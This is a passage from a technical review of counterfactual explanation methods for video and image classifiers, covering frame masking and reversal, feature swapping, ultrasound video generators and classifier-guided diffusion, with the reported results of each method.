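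To test their masks, Li and colleagues start from a blank clip, restore the pixels in order of importance and average the probability of the correct class along the way. On UCF101-24, with a convolutional network called R(2+1)D, their method scored 0.80, compared with 0.75 for the best of nine older methods and 0.21 for a random order. For some basketball clips, the most important 5% of pixels showed the backboard and not the player, although the classifier is supposed to recognise actions.

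The method did worse on Something-Something, a dataset of people doing things to arbitrary objects, where the action alone defines the class. It scored 0.39 there, while Grad-CAM, a heat-map method, scored 0.54 even though its maps barely followed the changes from frame to frame. A smooth mask evidently isn't enough to find what matters in a movement.

### Freezing and reversing frames

A mask over pixels removes the moving object along with its movement. Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting video features*, keep the object and stop the movement. Their mask has one value m_t per frame, and each new frame is a mixture of the original frame and the new frame before it:

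$$x'_t=(1-m_t)\,x_t+m_t\,x'_{t-1}.$$

When m_t = 1, the previous frame repeats. The loss is the sum of the class score, a penalty for long masks and a penalty for broken-up masks, so gradient descent searches for a short, continuous stretch of frames that lowers the class score when frozen. A second version plays the selected stretch in reverse.

Mänttäri and colleagues compared I3D, a network that treats time as a third spatial axis, with a C-LSTM, a recurrent network that processes frames in order. They trained both on Something-Something and on KTH, a small dataset of six actions such as clapping and running. Before learning any masks, they reversed whole clips and measured the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections.

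| Network and dataset | Normal order | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| I3D, Something-Something | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| C-LSTM, Something-Something | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| I3D, KTH | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| C-LSTM, KTH | 0.84 | 0.78 |

Even a perfect classifier would lose accuracy on Something-Something when the videos run backwards, because reversal turns "moving something from left to right" into a different class. More notably, both network designs depend heavily on order on this dataset and hardly at all on the other. *Only Time Can Tell* (2019) similarly argues that results about the value of motion often reflect which categories a dataset contains. A network's ability to use order is weak evidence that a particular trained classifier uses it.

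The learned masks allow a closer look at single clips. These are I3D's probabilities for the class it originally gave:

| Clip | Original | Stretch frozen | Stretch reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clapping | 0.999 | 0.026 | 0.999 |
| Two objects moving apart | 0.994 | 0.083 | 0.856 |
| An object moving up | 0.804 | 0.016 | 0.667 |
| Camera turning upwards | 0.990 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

Clapping is the easiest to interpret. I3D relied on hand movement, but the direction of the movement made no difference, because a clap looks much the same backwards. No heat map could separate the effect of movement from that of direction.

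The object moving up is harder to interpret, because reversing part of a clip doesn't reverse the whole movement. Mänttäri and colleagues give an example in which frames 4 to 8 of a 16-frame clip run backwards, so the order becomes 1, 2, 3, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 9 and so on. An object that rises one step per frame now jumps up five steps, sinks for four frames and jumps up five again, so it still finishes higher than it started. If the classifier's score stays high, the untouched frames may be responsible, and if it falls, the jumps may be.

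On Something-Something, the average mask covered 6.2 of 16 frames for I3D and 9.9 for the C-LSTM. Mänttäri and colleagues take this as a sign that I3D reacts to shorter events. They may be right, but mask length also depends on the penalty in the loss, and they note that the masks were often too short to bring the C-LSTM's score all the way down.

*Play Fair* (2020) scores single frames instead of stretches of video. It gives each frame a Shapley value, which in game theory is a player's fair share of a reward that the players earned together. Here the players are frames and the reward is the classifier's output. The method calculates a frame's share by comparing the outputs for shorter sequences of frames with and without that frame.

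### Swapping in part of another image

All of these methods remove information, whereas *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) adds information from a second image. To explain why a classifier labelled a bird "Crested Auklet" and not "Red Faced Cormorant", the method takes an image that the classifier does label "Red Faced Cormorant", called the distractor. It then searches for the fewest pieces of the distractor that would change the first image's label if they were put into that image.

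The swap takes place in the network's feature grid, not in the pixels. If f(I) is the grid for the original image I and f(I′) the grid for the distractor, the edited grid is

$$f(I^*)=(1-a)\circ f(I)+a\circ P f(I').$$

The vector a has a 1 for each cell to replace, and the matrix P determines which distractor cell goes there. Goyal and colleagues' bird classifier has a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so there are 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible single swaps. They try them all, keep the one that most raises the probability of the target class, and repeat until that class is more probable than the original class. This took 7.4 swaps on average for a randomly chosen target species and 5.3 for a similar-looking one.

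Unlike the tube method, this one continues until the label flips. Goyal and colleagues also tested whether the explanation depends on the target class, which Kanehira and colleagues did not. When they changed the distractor image but kept its class, the most important cell in the original image stayed the same 78% of the time, compared with 42% when they changed the class. This is good evidence that the choice of cells depends on which target class the user asks about.

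The swaps don't always make sense. The selected cells lay on the bird 97% of the time, but the two cells in a swap showed the same body part only 20% of the time. In one example, the method replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) requires both regions to show the same part and draws on several distractor images, which made its explanations 27% more consistent in this respect than a competing method's.

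The classifier also never sees an edited photograph. The composite pictures in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* only illustrate the swap of feature cells, and a cell can contain information from well beyond the patch that represents it. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) adds that swapping features between real images can cause more artifacts than using a generated counterpart of the original.

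Goyal and colleagues tested whether the explanations help people learn to tell birds apart. Twenty-six graduate students scored 78.8% after training with counterfactual explanations, 74.3% with Grad-CAM heat maps and 71.1% with no explanation. The advantage over heat maps had a confidence level of only 51%, so the experiment doesn't establish that swapping teaches better than highlighting.

No published method seems to swap regions between two videos. Wang and colleagues describe counterfactual research on video as very limited, and the only closely related early method they name, by Kanehira and colleagues, doesn't swap anything. Researchers continue to develop region swapping for still images, for instance in *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2025).

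### When the classifier reacts to the blank

If blacking out a runner lowers a classifier's score for "running" from 0.9 to 0.2, the score may have dropped because the runner is missing or because the black rectangle is there. The classifier learned from ordinary footage, which doesn't contain black rectangles, so its output for a clip with one could be almost anything.

In video, a blank that follows the runner hides the runner's appearance but keeps some of the movement. The frames no longer show any legs, only a dark shape crossing the track at running speed.

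Fong and Vedaldi found early on that, without safeguards, their optimisation produced masks that lowered the score by creating something strange, much as an adversarial perturbation does. These masks drew elaborate swirls along the rim of a cup, or put sharp artifacts into the sky instead of deleting a pole. To counter this, they shifted the image slightly at random during the search, penalised jagged masks and built each mask from a coarse grid of 28 by 28 cells. As a result, the method tends to miss very small objects.

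Li and colleagues found that the problem also affects evaluation. A common test deletes pixels in order of importance and scores a method higher if the predicted probability falls quickly. Random maps beat Grad-CAM on this test. When a fifth of the pixels were deleted from one clip, a person could recognise the randomly damaged version more easily, but the network gave it a lower probability. Li and colleagues dropped the test because, in their view, the scattered holes act like an adversarial attack.

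Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes a Video a Video*, show how large the error can be. They gave C3D, a network trained on 16-frame clips, one frame repeated sixteen times. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 54% on UCF101 (101 actions) and from 47% to 31% on Kinetics (400 actions). Movement therefore appears to account for about 25 points of accuracy on UCF101.

But C3D was trained on moving clips, so a frozen clip is unlike its training data as well as lacking motion. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a generator to turn the single frame into 16 frames of plausible movement, with no information about how the real clip continued. This alone cut the gap on UCF101 from 25 points to 9. They then ran the network on several candidate frames and kept the one that gave the most confident prediction, whatever the class. The remaining gap was 6 points on UCF101 and 5 on Kinetics.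 For about 40% of the UCF101 classes, including "walking with dog", accuracy was within one point of the original or better, but the network still needed the real movement to recognize push-ups.

So most of the first drop wasn't due to missing information about the action. The figure of 6 points is less certain. Huang and colleagues call it an upper bound on the effect of motion, but choosing the best frame gives the network help it doesn't get with the original clip. When they chose the frame using the correct label, single-frame accuracy on Kinetics was 11 points higher than with the full video, which by the same reasoning would mean that motion lowers accuracy. The generator also has an advantage, because they trained it to reproduce C3D's own internal features.

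Each way of making the altered clip more natural has a cost:

- **Blur** avoids hard edges but leaves colour and layout behind. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a person can still tell that a musician is holding a flute after someone blurs it, although a network may not. Li and colleagues blur each frame separately, so a blurred runner still crosses the screen.
- **Frozen frames** are each realistic, but the stillness isn't, as C3D's 25-point drop shows.
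- **Inpainting** fills the hole with something that could plausibly have been there. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, use a generative model for this and report more compact saliency maps with fewer artifacts. But good inpainting needs a very large model, and the result now depends on that model too. Given an athlete in mid-vault with the pole erased, it may well paint the pole back in.
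- **Retraining** the network on masked clips makes the masks familiar. Li and colleagues use this as an extra check on their maps. It takes a great deal of computing, and the retrained network is no longer the one that the user wanted to explain.

### A dot that moves right

Even a perfect fill would leave a more basic limit. For example, a three-frame clip shows a dot at position 1, then 2, then 3. The classifier returns "right", and the user asks why not "left".

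Each frame can stay or go, which gives eight versions of the clip:

| Frames kept | Dot positions | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1, 2, 3 | Right |
| First and second | 1, 2 | Right |
| First and third | 1, 3 | Right |
| Second and third | 2, 3 | Right |
| First | 1 | None |
| Second | 2 | None |
| Third | 3 | None |
| None | – | None |

The dot never moves left. A longer clip wouldn't help, because removing numbers from a rising sequence can't make it fall. Freezing gives 1, 1, 3 or 1, 2, 2 or 1, 1, 1, which don't fall either. A classifier that must choose one of four labels might still return "left" for one of the motionless versions. This would count as a flip, but the user would learn nothing about leftward movement from it, because the clip doesn't contain any.

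Reversing the clip gives 3, 2, 1, which is what the user asked about. This is an excellent counterfactual for a dot on a plain background. But in a clip of a cyclist on a busy street, reversal also makes pedestrians walk backwards, smoke sink into chimneys and the cyclist ride backwards. If the classifier now returns "left", any of these changes could be the reason. Mirroring every frame keeps events in their proper order, but it also flips the street, the lettering on the signs and the side of the road people drive on.

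Swapping can in principle change the dot and nothing else. In the first frame, one patch has to put a dot at position 3 and another has to cover the dot at position 1. The third frame needs the opposite pair. Even this very simple movement therefore takes four patches, each in the right place in the right frame. After the first patch, the first frame has either two dots or none. A search that chooses one swap at a time, like Goyal and colleagues', could easily choose the wrong swaps because the early steps don't yet show a dot moving left.

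An arm is much harder to swap than a dot because its replacement has to join the shoulder in every frame, match the light and the camera angle, and move at the right speed. Another clip also has to contain such an arm. Some swaps between still images already failed because the birds were in different poses, and in a video this problem arises in every frame.

Methods that reuse footage therefore work best when the reason for a label is already in the clip. They identified the spoon by blurring it, the moving hands by freezing them and the backboard by blurring everything else. A user can repeat these tests without relying on a second model to explain the classifier. But deleting, freezing and reversing footage can't add what is missing, just as the tube method couldn't show that a long jump lacks a pole. Explaining why the classifier didn't label a clip of someone standing still as "waving"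 requires frames in which the arm goes up. Later methods, such as Wang and colleagues', generate those frames.

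## Generated videos that do not consult the classifier, 2022 to 2026

The first generators of counterfactual video came from cardiology and weren't built to explain a classifier. Reynaud, Vlontzos and colleagues (2022) built *D'ARTAGNAN* to show doctors what a patient's ultrasound would look like if the heart pumped better or worse. They measured pumping by ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. A ventricle that shrinks from 120 to 48 millilitres has an ejection fraction of 60%. To show the same heart at 30%, a generator has to stop the contraction at 84 millilitres in every beat and make the surrounding tissue move to match.

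### D'ARTAGNAN

D'ARTAGNAN combines an idea from the theory of causation with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes videos and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. In Judea Pearl's theory of causation, a counterfactual question changes one cause and keeps the background circumstances as they were. Here the video Y depends on the ejection fraction X, on what is known about the patient, Z, and on random influences U that nobody measured. A twin network produces the real and the hypothetical outcome from the same Z and U:

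$$\hat Y=G(X,Z,U),\qquad \hat Y^{*}=G(X^{*},Z,U).$$

If each outcome had its own U, the two videos would also differ by chance.

Reynaud and colleagues use the whole original clip as Z and a single network G for both outcomes. G is hard to train because no footage exists of the same heartbeat at two ejection fractions. When G receives the true value, its output has to match the original clip. When G receives a value at least 10 points away, there is no correct video to compare with. A regressor (a network that outputs a number) then estimates the ejection fraction from G's output, and training penalises any gap between this estimate and the requested value. The discriminator, which assesses single frames, penalises output that doesn't resemble real ultrasound.

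Reynaud and colleagues train the regressor first, then freeze it and use it only to train the video generator. The regressor therefore influences the generated videos, but they don't examine how it arrives at its estimates.

The footage comes from EchoNet-Dynamic, a public collection of 10,030 heart ultrasound clips, each with an ejection fraction measured by hand. The model was trained on 7,227 clips, after those shorter than two seconds were dropped. To make one counterfactual video, the method draws 100 random values of U, generates a video from each, and keeps the one whose ejection fraction reading is closest to the requested value.

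The causal theory assumes that every ejection fraction is possible for a given Z. This can't hold when Z is the whole clip, because the clip already shows how well the heart pumps. D'ARTAGNAN is better understood as a tool for editing a video to show a chosen ejection fraction than as a way to estimate what would have happened to the patient.

### A cascade of diffusion models

Reynaud, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Conditioned Cascaded Video Diffusion Models for Precise Echocardiogram Synthesis*, replaced the input clip with a single frame. A frame shows the patient's anatomy and the style of the picture, but reveals little about how the heart moves. They also replaced the GAN with a cascade of diffusion models, in which one model makes a small video with few frames and later ones add frames and pixels. The largest version has four stages:

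| Stage | Frame size | Frames | Frames per second | Denoising steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 16 | 8 | 32 |
| 2 | 56 × 56 | 32 | 16 | 32 |
| 3 | 56 × 56 | 64 | 32 | 32 |
| 4 | 112 × 112 | 64 | 32 | 64 |

Every stage receives the frame I and the requested ejection fraction λ as a plain number, and stages 2 to 4 also receive the previous stage's video. Varshney and colleagues group this method with those guided by text prompts, but Reynaud and colleagues removed the text encoder because they wanted precise control over a clinical value.

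In training, they take a real two-second clip y, its measured ejection fraction and a random frame from the same recording. They add noise n of strength σ to the clip, and the denoiser D learns to recover the original:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\lVert D(y+n;\sigma,I,\lambda)-y\rVert_2^2.$$

This loss includes no regressor, so the denoiser learns what a given ejection fraction looks like only from videos of real hearts. Each stage trains separately for 48 hours on eight A100 processors. The later stages train on real low-resolution videos with a little noise added, which prepares them for the imperfect videos they will receive from the previous stage.

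Sampling starts from pure noise and lowers the noise level t in steps:

$$d_i=\frac{x_i-D(x_i;t_i)}{t_i},\qquad x_{i+1}=x_i+(t_{i+1}-t_i)\,d_i.$$

For instance, if the noise level falls from 10 to 8, the video moves a fifth of the way towards the denoiser's current estimate of the clean clip. The sampler then computes the slope d again at the new point and uses the average of the two slopes. It also adds a little fresh noise before many of the steps. The four-stage cascade takes 279 seconds to generate one video, compared with about one second for D'ARTAGNAN.

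Three clinicians each judged whether 100 clips were real or fake. They labelled 64% of the real clips and 57% of the counterfactual clips as real. The counterfactual clips came from a one-stage version, which has the best image quality but follows the requested ejection fraction least closely.

One purpose of the generator is to supply training data for unusual hearts. Using generated videos for about half of a 790-clip training set, to balance its ejection fractions, raised a regressor's R² from 0.56 to 0.59, but the same treatment of a 1,580-clip set lowered it from 0.73 to 0.69. Among later heart generators, *HeartBeat* (2024) combines several kinds of control signal, and *ControlEchoSynth* (2025) uses controlled video diffusion to improve models that estimate the ejection fraction.

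### What the accuracy figures measure

Both teams report how closely the ejection fraction of the generated video matches the request:

| Generator | Input besides the request | Videos per request | R² | Mean absolute error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D'ARTAGNAN | Whole clip | Best of 100 | 0.51 | 15.7 | 0.79 |
| One-stage diffusion | One frame | Best of 3 | 0.64 | 9.65 | 0.53 |
| Two-stage cascade | One frame | Best of 3 | 0.89 | 4.81 | 0.53 |
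| Four-stage cascade | One frame | Best of 3 | 0.93 | 3.77 | 0.48 |

The mean absolute error is in percentage points. R² would be 0 for a generator that always produced the average requested value, and 1 for one that always produced exactly the value requested.

The gap between D'ARTAGNAN and the cascades is real, but the requests weren't equally hard. R² depends on how widely the requested values vary, so one can estimate their spread from R² and the published errors. The standard deviation was about 26 points for D'ARTAGNAN and about 20 for the cascades, for which Reynaud and colleagues drew values between 15% and 85%.

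A regressor made all the measurements of ejection fraction in the generated hearts, and it also chose which video to keep. For the cascades, this selection probably makes the result look much more accurate. If the ejection fractions of the three candidates were independent and normally distributed around the requested value, the average error of the best candidate would be less than half that of a single video.

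If D'ARTAGNAN's 100 attempts were independent and scattered around the requested ejection fraction, the best should almost always land within a point of it. Instead, the best attempt misses by 15.7 on average, which suggests that the random input U hardly affects the ejection fraction and that the generator misses many requests however many attempts it makes. Reynaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the cause was the original clip, which ties the output to the old movement. Access to the whole clip also explains why D'ARTAGNAN has the higher SSIM, since the generator can copy most of it.

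These figures measure how well a generator follows instructions, not how well a method explains a model, although Varshney and colleagues use them to rank their own explanation method against both generators. Suppose one regressor estimates the ejection fraction from the size of the ventricle, and another from how far the valve at its base moves. A convincing video of a weak heart will change both the size and the movement, so the two regressors could return the same reading, and therefore the same R² and error, for different reasons.

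### A counterfactual without a video

Zong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Text-Guided Fine-grained Counterfactual Inference for Short Video Fake News Detection*, use "counterfactual" in yet another sense. Their system decides whether a short news video is real or fake from its title, transcript, comments, information about the user, pictures and sound. Such a detector can learn shortcuts. In one of their examples, the detector labels a story real because a comment contains the word "real".

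Existing networks first turn each input into features. A text model, helped by short analyses from ChatGPT, then acts as teacher to a video model and an audio model, and a final network combines all three. To remove shortcuts, Zong and colleagues add noise to the features x₀, as in the training of a diffusion model, and treat the noisy features x_t as the counterfactual. The detector makes a prediction from each version, and the difference is

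$$\hat p=p(x_0)-p(x_t).$$

Training compares the correct label with p̂ instead of the ordinary prediction. If the detector gives "fake" a probability of 0.9 for the clean features and still 0.8 for the noisy ones, the difference is only 0.1 and the loss is high. Training therefore rewards the detector for relying on content that the noise destroys. After training, the detector uses the ordinary prediction p(x₀) and needs no counterfactual.

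Zong and colleagues' method adds noise to features, not pixels, so it produces no video for a person to watch. It also uses the counterfactuals to change the detector, whereas an explanation leaves its target fixed. The detector's predictions are part of the training loss, and "text-guided" in the paper's title refers to the teacher. Varshney and colleagues are therefore wrong to list the work among text-guided generators that operate on pixels and use the target model only for evaluation afterwards. The method may well produce a better detector, but it isn't an early form of counterfactual video.

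### Editing video with text

Unlike a heart generator, which can change only what its training labels measure, text-driven editors accept any change that someone can describe, such as "she is young". Many of these editors adapt a still-image diffusion model to video. They first run a deterministic sampler backwards to find the noise that would reproduce the original clip, which is called inversion, and then run it forwards with a new prompt. Each editor has its own way of keeping the frames consistent. TokenFlow, for example, edits a few key frames and spreads the changes to the others.

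Spyrou, Vlontzos and colleagues (2025) noticed that such edits often ignore how attributes depend on one another. Their method, described in *Causally Steered Diffusion for Automated Video Counterfactual Generation*, starts from a causal graph of age, gender, beard and baldness in which, for instance, gender affects whether someone has a beard. GPT-4 receives the graph and a description of the original clip, and writes a prompt for the requested change. The editor makes a video from the prompt, GPT-4 criticises and rewrites the prompt after examining one frame, and the editor makes a new video. They allow two rounds and call the criticism a "textual gradient", although it involves no derivative. The method does not need access to the editor's internals.

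A further instruction, causal decoupling, tells GPT-4 to ignore an attribute's causes when changing that attribute. For example, the prompt for adding a beard to a woman leaves out her gender, because the word "woman" would make the editor less likely to add one.

Spyrou and colleagues tested the method on 67 clips of faces, with 24 frames each. To score an edit, they showed a frame to another vision-language model, LLaVA-NeXT, and asked a multiple-choice question about the attribute. With TokenFlow as the editor, it gave the intended answer this often:

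| Attribute changed | First prompt | Paraphrased prompt | Steered | Steered with decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Gender | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Beard | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Baldness | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

For beards, this is an increase from 26 clips to 51. The edits also change the picture slightly more, with LPIPS rising from 0.227 to 0.253. All four attributes are visible in a single frame, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method can change a movement. *CounterVid*, the 2026 pipeline that edits a frame to show how another action would end, does change the action.

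Spyrou and colleagues do not use a target classifier in their experiments, but one could run any face classifier on the edited clips. The causal graph would then have both a benefit and a drawback. In one example, an old man with a beard turns into a young man without one. This may be a sensible depiction of him as a young man, but if an emotion classifier changed its label, one couldn't tell whether it had responded to the age or to the beard.

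A test of a classifier should change as little as possible besides the feature being tested, but a causal counterfactual also changes whatever that feature affects. Causal decoupling is therefore the more useful part of the method for this kind of test, even though it produces people who are rare in real life.

### Probing a classifier and explaining it

Varshney and colleagues object that a generator which gets no feedback from the target model can make plausible videos that reveal little about the model's decision and may even mislead. In the example with the two regressors, a viewer compares a strong heartbeat with a generated weak one, sees that the ventricle barely contracts in the weak one, and concludes that the model measures the ventricle. If the model actually follows the valve, that conclusion is wrong, even though every frame is accurate and the reading matches the request.

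This is a good argument against presenting such a video as an explanation. It doesn't make the video useless, because one can still run a controlled test with it: change one named factor and see whether the model responds. If g is the generator, x the original frame or clip, a and a′ two values of the factor, ε the random noise and f the target model, the response is

$$\Delta=f\bigl(g(x,a',\varepsilon)\bigr)-f\bigl(g(x,a,\varepsilon)\bigr).$$

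Both videos in a comparison should come from the generator, with the same noise, because comparing a generated video with the original would mix the effect of the factor with the effect of generation. In the two-stage heart cascade, SSIM with the original clip is 0.54 when the requested ejection fraction is the true one and 0.53 when it is different. Changing the ejection fraction therefore accounts for almost none of the measured difference from the original. Reynaud and colleagues attribute the low similarity to speckle, the random grain of ultrasound images.

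This kind of test benefits from videos made without the target model's influence. A search that follows a model's gradients can end in an adversarial perturbation. A generator trained only on real footage is unlikely to produce one, so a large response more probably comes from something visible. The same pairs of videos can also test many models, and an auditor can choose which factor to vary based on its legal or medical importance. An employer who wants to know whether an emotion classifier treats older applicants differently needs this test, and may not care what else affects the classifier's output.

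If the classifier's output changes when the generator varies a factor, the classifier is sensitive to something the generator changed, which may not be the factor itself. For example, if a hospital had scanned most of its patients with weak hearts on an older machine, a generator trained on that footage might add some of the machine's image grain whenever someone requested a low ejection fraction. Giving the generator a frame from the original patient's video reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

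If the model's output doesn't change, the model may be insensitive to the factor, or the generator may have failed to change the factor. D'ARTAGNAN's average error of 15.7 points makes generator failure a plausible explanation. Confirming the change requires a check independent of the target model, such as having a clinician measure the ventricle in the generated clip. Reynaud and colleagues did a limited check of this kind in 2022, when they used a separate network to trace the ventricle in one example and plotted its area over time.

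Even with a perfect generator, the test wouldn't explain a particular decision. A classifier may become slightly less confident in "happy" when a face looks older, but still have chosen "happy" because of the mouth. Finding that out would require testing the mouth too, and then everything else that might matter. The test can only reveal reasons that are on the list of features someone chose to test, as with Kanehira and colleagues' fixed list of attributes.

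Wang and colleagues found a case that such a list would probably have missed. Their action classifier returned "kicking" for people who were only stepping backwards, because many of the kicking videos in its training data also showed a second person dodging the kick. Someone testing the classifier would hardly have thought to remove the kick and keep the dodge. They would sensibly have varied the height of the leg or the speed of the kick instead, and might have found that the classifier responded to both. Wang and colleagues found the dodge because the classifier's output guided their search, and they confirmed its role by looking through the training videos. With the dodge on the list, a controlled test becomes useful again. One could generate many clips of people stepping backwards with nobody kicking, and count how often the classifier returns "kicking".

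## Guided image diffusion, the source of the later methods

The heart generators and text editors described above do not use the target classifier. The technique for including it came from research on still images. In classifier guidance, a classifier's gradient steers each denoising step of a diffusion model towards a chosen class. Researchers first used this to generate better images, and from 2022 to explain the classifier itself.

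### The guidance formula

At each step, the diffusion model receives a mixture x_t of picture and noise and predicts the noise in it, ε_θ(x_t). Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, shift that prediction:

$$\hat\varepsilon(x_t)=\varepsilon_\theta(x_t)-s\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log f(y\mid x_t).$$

Here y is the target class, and f(y | x_t) is the probability that the classifier assigns to y given the mixture x_t. The gradient ∇ has one entry for each pixel value, equal to the rate at which the log-probability changes as that value increases. As before, ᾱ_t shrinks as the noise grows. The scale s sets the strength of the guidance.

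Suppose brightening one pixel would make "zebra" more probable. The gradient is positive there, so the formula lowers the noise predicted for that pixel. The sampler then subtracts less noise from it, and the pixel ends up brighter.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which splits the direction towards pictures of class y into two parts:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid y)=\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)+\nabla_{x_t}\log f(y\mid x_t).$$

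The first term points towards natural images in general, and the second towards images of the class. A trained denoiser supplies the first term, because its noise prediction is that term multiplied by −√(1−ᾱ_t). Multiplying the equation by the same factor gives the guidance formula with s = 1.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a scale of 1 was too weak. The classifier gave the requested class a probability of about 50%, but the pictures didn't look like that class. This was an early sign that a classifier can respond to a class that people can't see in the picture. Larger scales raised the probability to nearly 100%. Going from 1 to 10 also improved FID from 33.0 to 12.0, but reduced variety.

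### A classifier that learned from clean pictures

Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifier on noisy pictures so that it could guide diffusion. This doesn't work for explaining an existing classifier, because a retrained classifier is a different model. An ordinary classifier's training data contain nothing like the noisy mixture at ᾱ_t = 0.25, where the picture is scaled by 0.5 and the noise by 0.87. The classifier's output on such a mixture may be close to arbitrary, and its gradient may have little to do with the class.

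Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, solved this by giving the classifier only clean images. Their method, DiME, adds noise to the original image up to step 60 of 200, then removes it step by step. At each step, it first runs the denoiser without guidance until it has a clean image. The target classifier scores this image, and a second loss measures its distance from the original. The gradient of the combined loss then guides a single denoising step from the noisy image, and the process repeats from the result. The unguided runs shorten from 60 steps to one, so each counterfactual takes about 1,800 denoising steps.

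The exact gradient would have to pass back through all the denoising steps in a round, which takes too much memory. Jeanneret and colleagues instead solve the mixing formula for the clean picture x̂ and treat the noise as fixed, which gives

$$\nabla_{x_t}L\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\,\nabla_{\hat x}L,$$

where L is the combined loss. This treats each pixel of the clean picture as if it depended only on the same pixel of the mixture, although the denoiser combines information from the whole picture. If the label doesn't flip, they raise the weight of the classifier's loss and try again, up to a fixed limit.

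On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, DiME reached an FID of 3.17 for a classifier that detects smiles, compared with 29.4 for the best earlier method (lower is better). DiME denoises repeatedly to avoid needing a classifier trained on noisy images, although Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid (2024) write in *CoLa-DCE* that it works only with such classifiers.

A cheaper remedy is to estimate the clean picture in one step, by subtracting all the predicted noise at once:

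$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) and several later methods use this estimate, which needs only one run of the denoiser per step. At high noise levels the estimate is blurred, because many different pictures could have produced the same noisy image and the estimate is close to their average.

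### Gradients that lead to adversarial perturbations

Even with clean input, an ordinary classifier's gradient tends to lead to adversarial perturbations, because faint patterns raise the probability quickly. Augustin and colleagues show this with a Swin transformer image classifier. When they guided a photograph of a ladybug towards "weevil", the image hardly changed, but the classifier gave "weevil" a probability of 0.99.

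The diffusion model does not remove a faint pattern, because the denoiser only moves the image towards natural pictures, and a ladybug with a faint pattern over it is already very close to one. The guidance also continues through the last steps, when hardly any noise is left to remove.

A robust classifier has more useful gradients. Faint patterns have much less effect on its output, so its gradient leads to changes that people can see. But robust classifiers are less accurate, and the classifier that someone wants to explain usually isn't one. Augustin and colleagues therefore borrow the gradient w of a second, robust classifier and keep it close to the target classifier's gradient v. If the angle between them is at most 30°, their method, DVCE, uses w. Otherwise it projects w onto the edge of a cone around v, which gives the direction

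$$u=\cos 30^\circ\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}+\sin 30^\circ\,\frac{w_\perp}{\lVert w_\perp\rVert},$$

where w_⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to v. Since u is less than 90° from v, a small enough step along u raises the target classifier's probability for the target class. DVCE also subtracts a gradient that measures distance from the original. It scales both gradients to a fixed length, so the same settings work for different pictures and classifiers.

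DVCE's pictures mostly show what the robust model associates with the class, even though the target classifier has the larger weight (0.87 against 0.5) and does change its label. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Schrodi, Farid and colleagues (2024) ran DVCE with the robust model alone and got very similar pictures. This is probably because v consists mostly of the faint patterns that the method was meant to avoid, so nearly everything a viewer can see comes from the robust model's smaller share.

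In DVCE's user study, twenty people judged the changes meaningful in 62% of its pictures, compared with 48% and 39% for two other methods. The study doesn't address this objection, because the target classifier was itself robust and DVCE didn't need a gradient from another classifier.

### Filtering the gradient

Schrodi and colleagues wanted to do without the second classifier. Their method, LDCE, works in latent space and checks the target classifier's gradient against the diffusion model itself. It uses an idea from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. A diffusion model that accepts a class name or a text prompt c can predict the noise in a latent z_t with the prompt and without it. The difference,

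$$\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\varepsilon_\theta(z_t),$$

corresponds, up to a factor, to the gradient of log p(c | z_t). The diffusion model therefore contains an implicit classifier, which LDCE can consult without training anything.

At each cell of the latent grid, LDCE measures the angle between this difference and the target classifier's guidance term, and sets that term to zero if the angle exceeds a threshold. The prompt contains the name of the target class, but it affects the picture only by determining which parts of the classifier's gradient remain.

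The filter made the images more realistic, but fewer of them changed the classifier's label. With a text-to-image model and a ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier, FID improved from 38.0 to 21.0, while the flip rate fell from 98.5% to 84.4%.

This filter favours features that the generator also associates with the class. If a classifier recognises "diving" by the swimming pool, a text-to-image model probably associates the word with pools too, so the filter keeps the pool. If the classifier relies on a broadcaster's logo in the corner, the generator may not associate the logo with diving, and the filter may remove the part of the gradient that would have exposed the shortcut. Schrodi and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can suppress the classifier's signal and suggest generating several counterfactuals with different noise.

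LDCE did find real weaknesses in classifiers, however. ResNet-50 had labelled a young bald eagle "kite", and the counterfactual gave the bird a white head, which bald eagles develop only with age. Schrodi and colleagues then collected more photographs of bald eagles without white heads, and ResNet-50 misclassified 88% of them.

For an age classifier, the counterfactuals added glasses to make faces look older. The effect held in a test on 100 portraits altered with a separate image editor. Adding glasses to young faces shifted the output by 7.6% towards "old", and removing them from older faces shifted it by 8.7% towards "young". These tests are better evidence than the counterfactuals that prompted them, because they don't depend on LDCE's filter.

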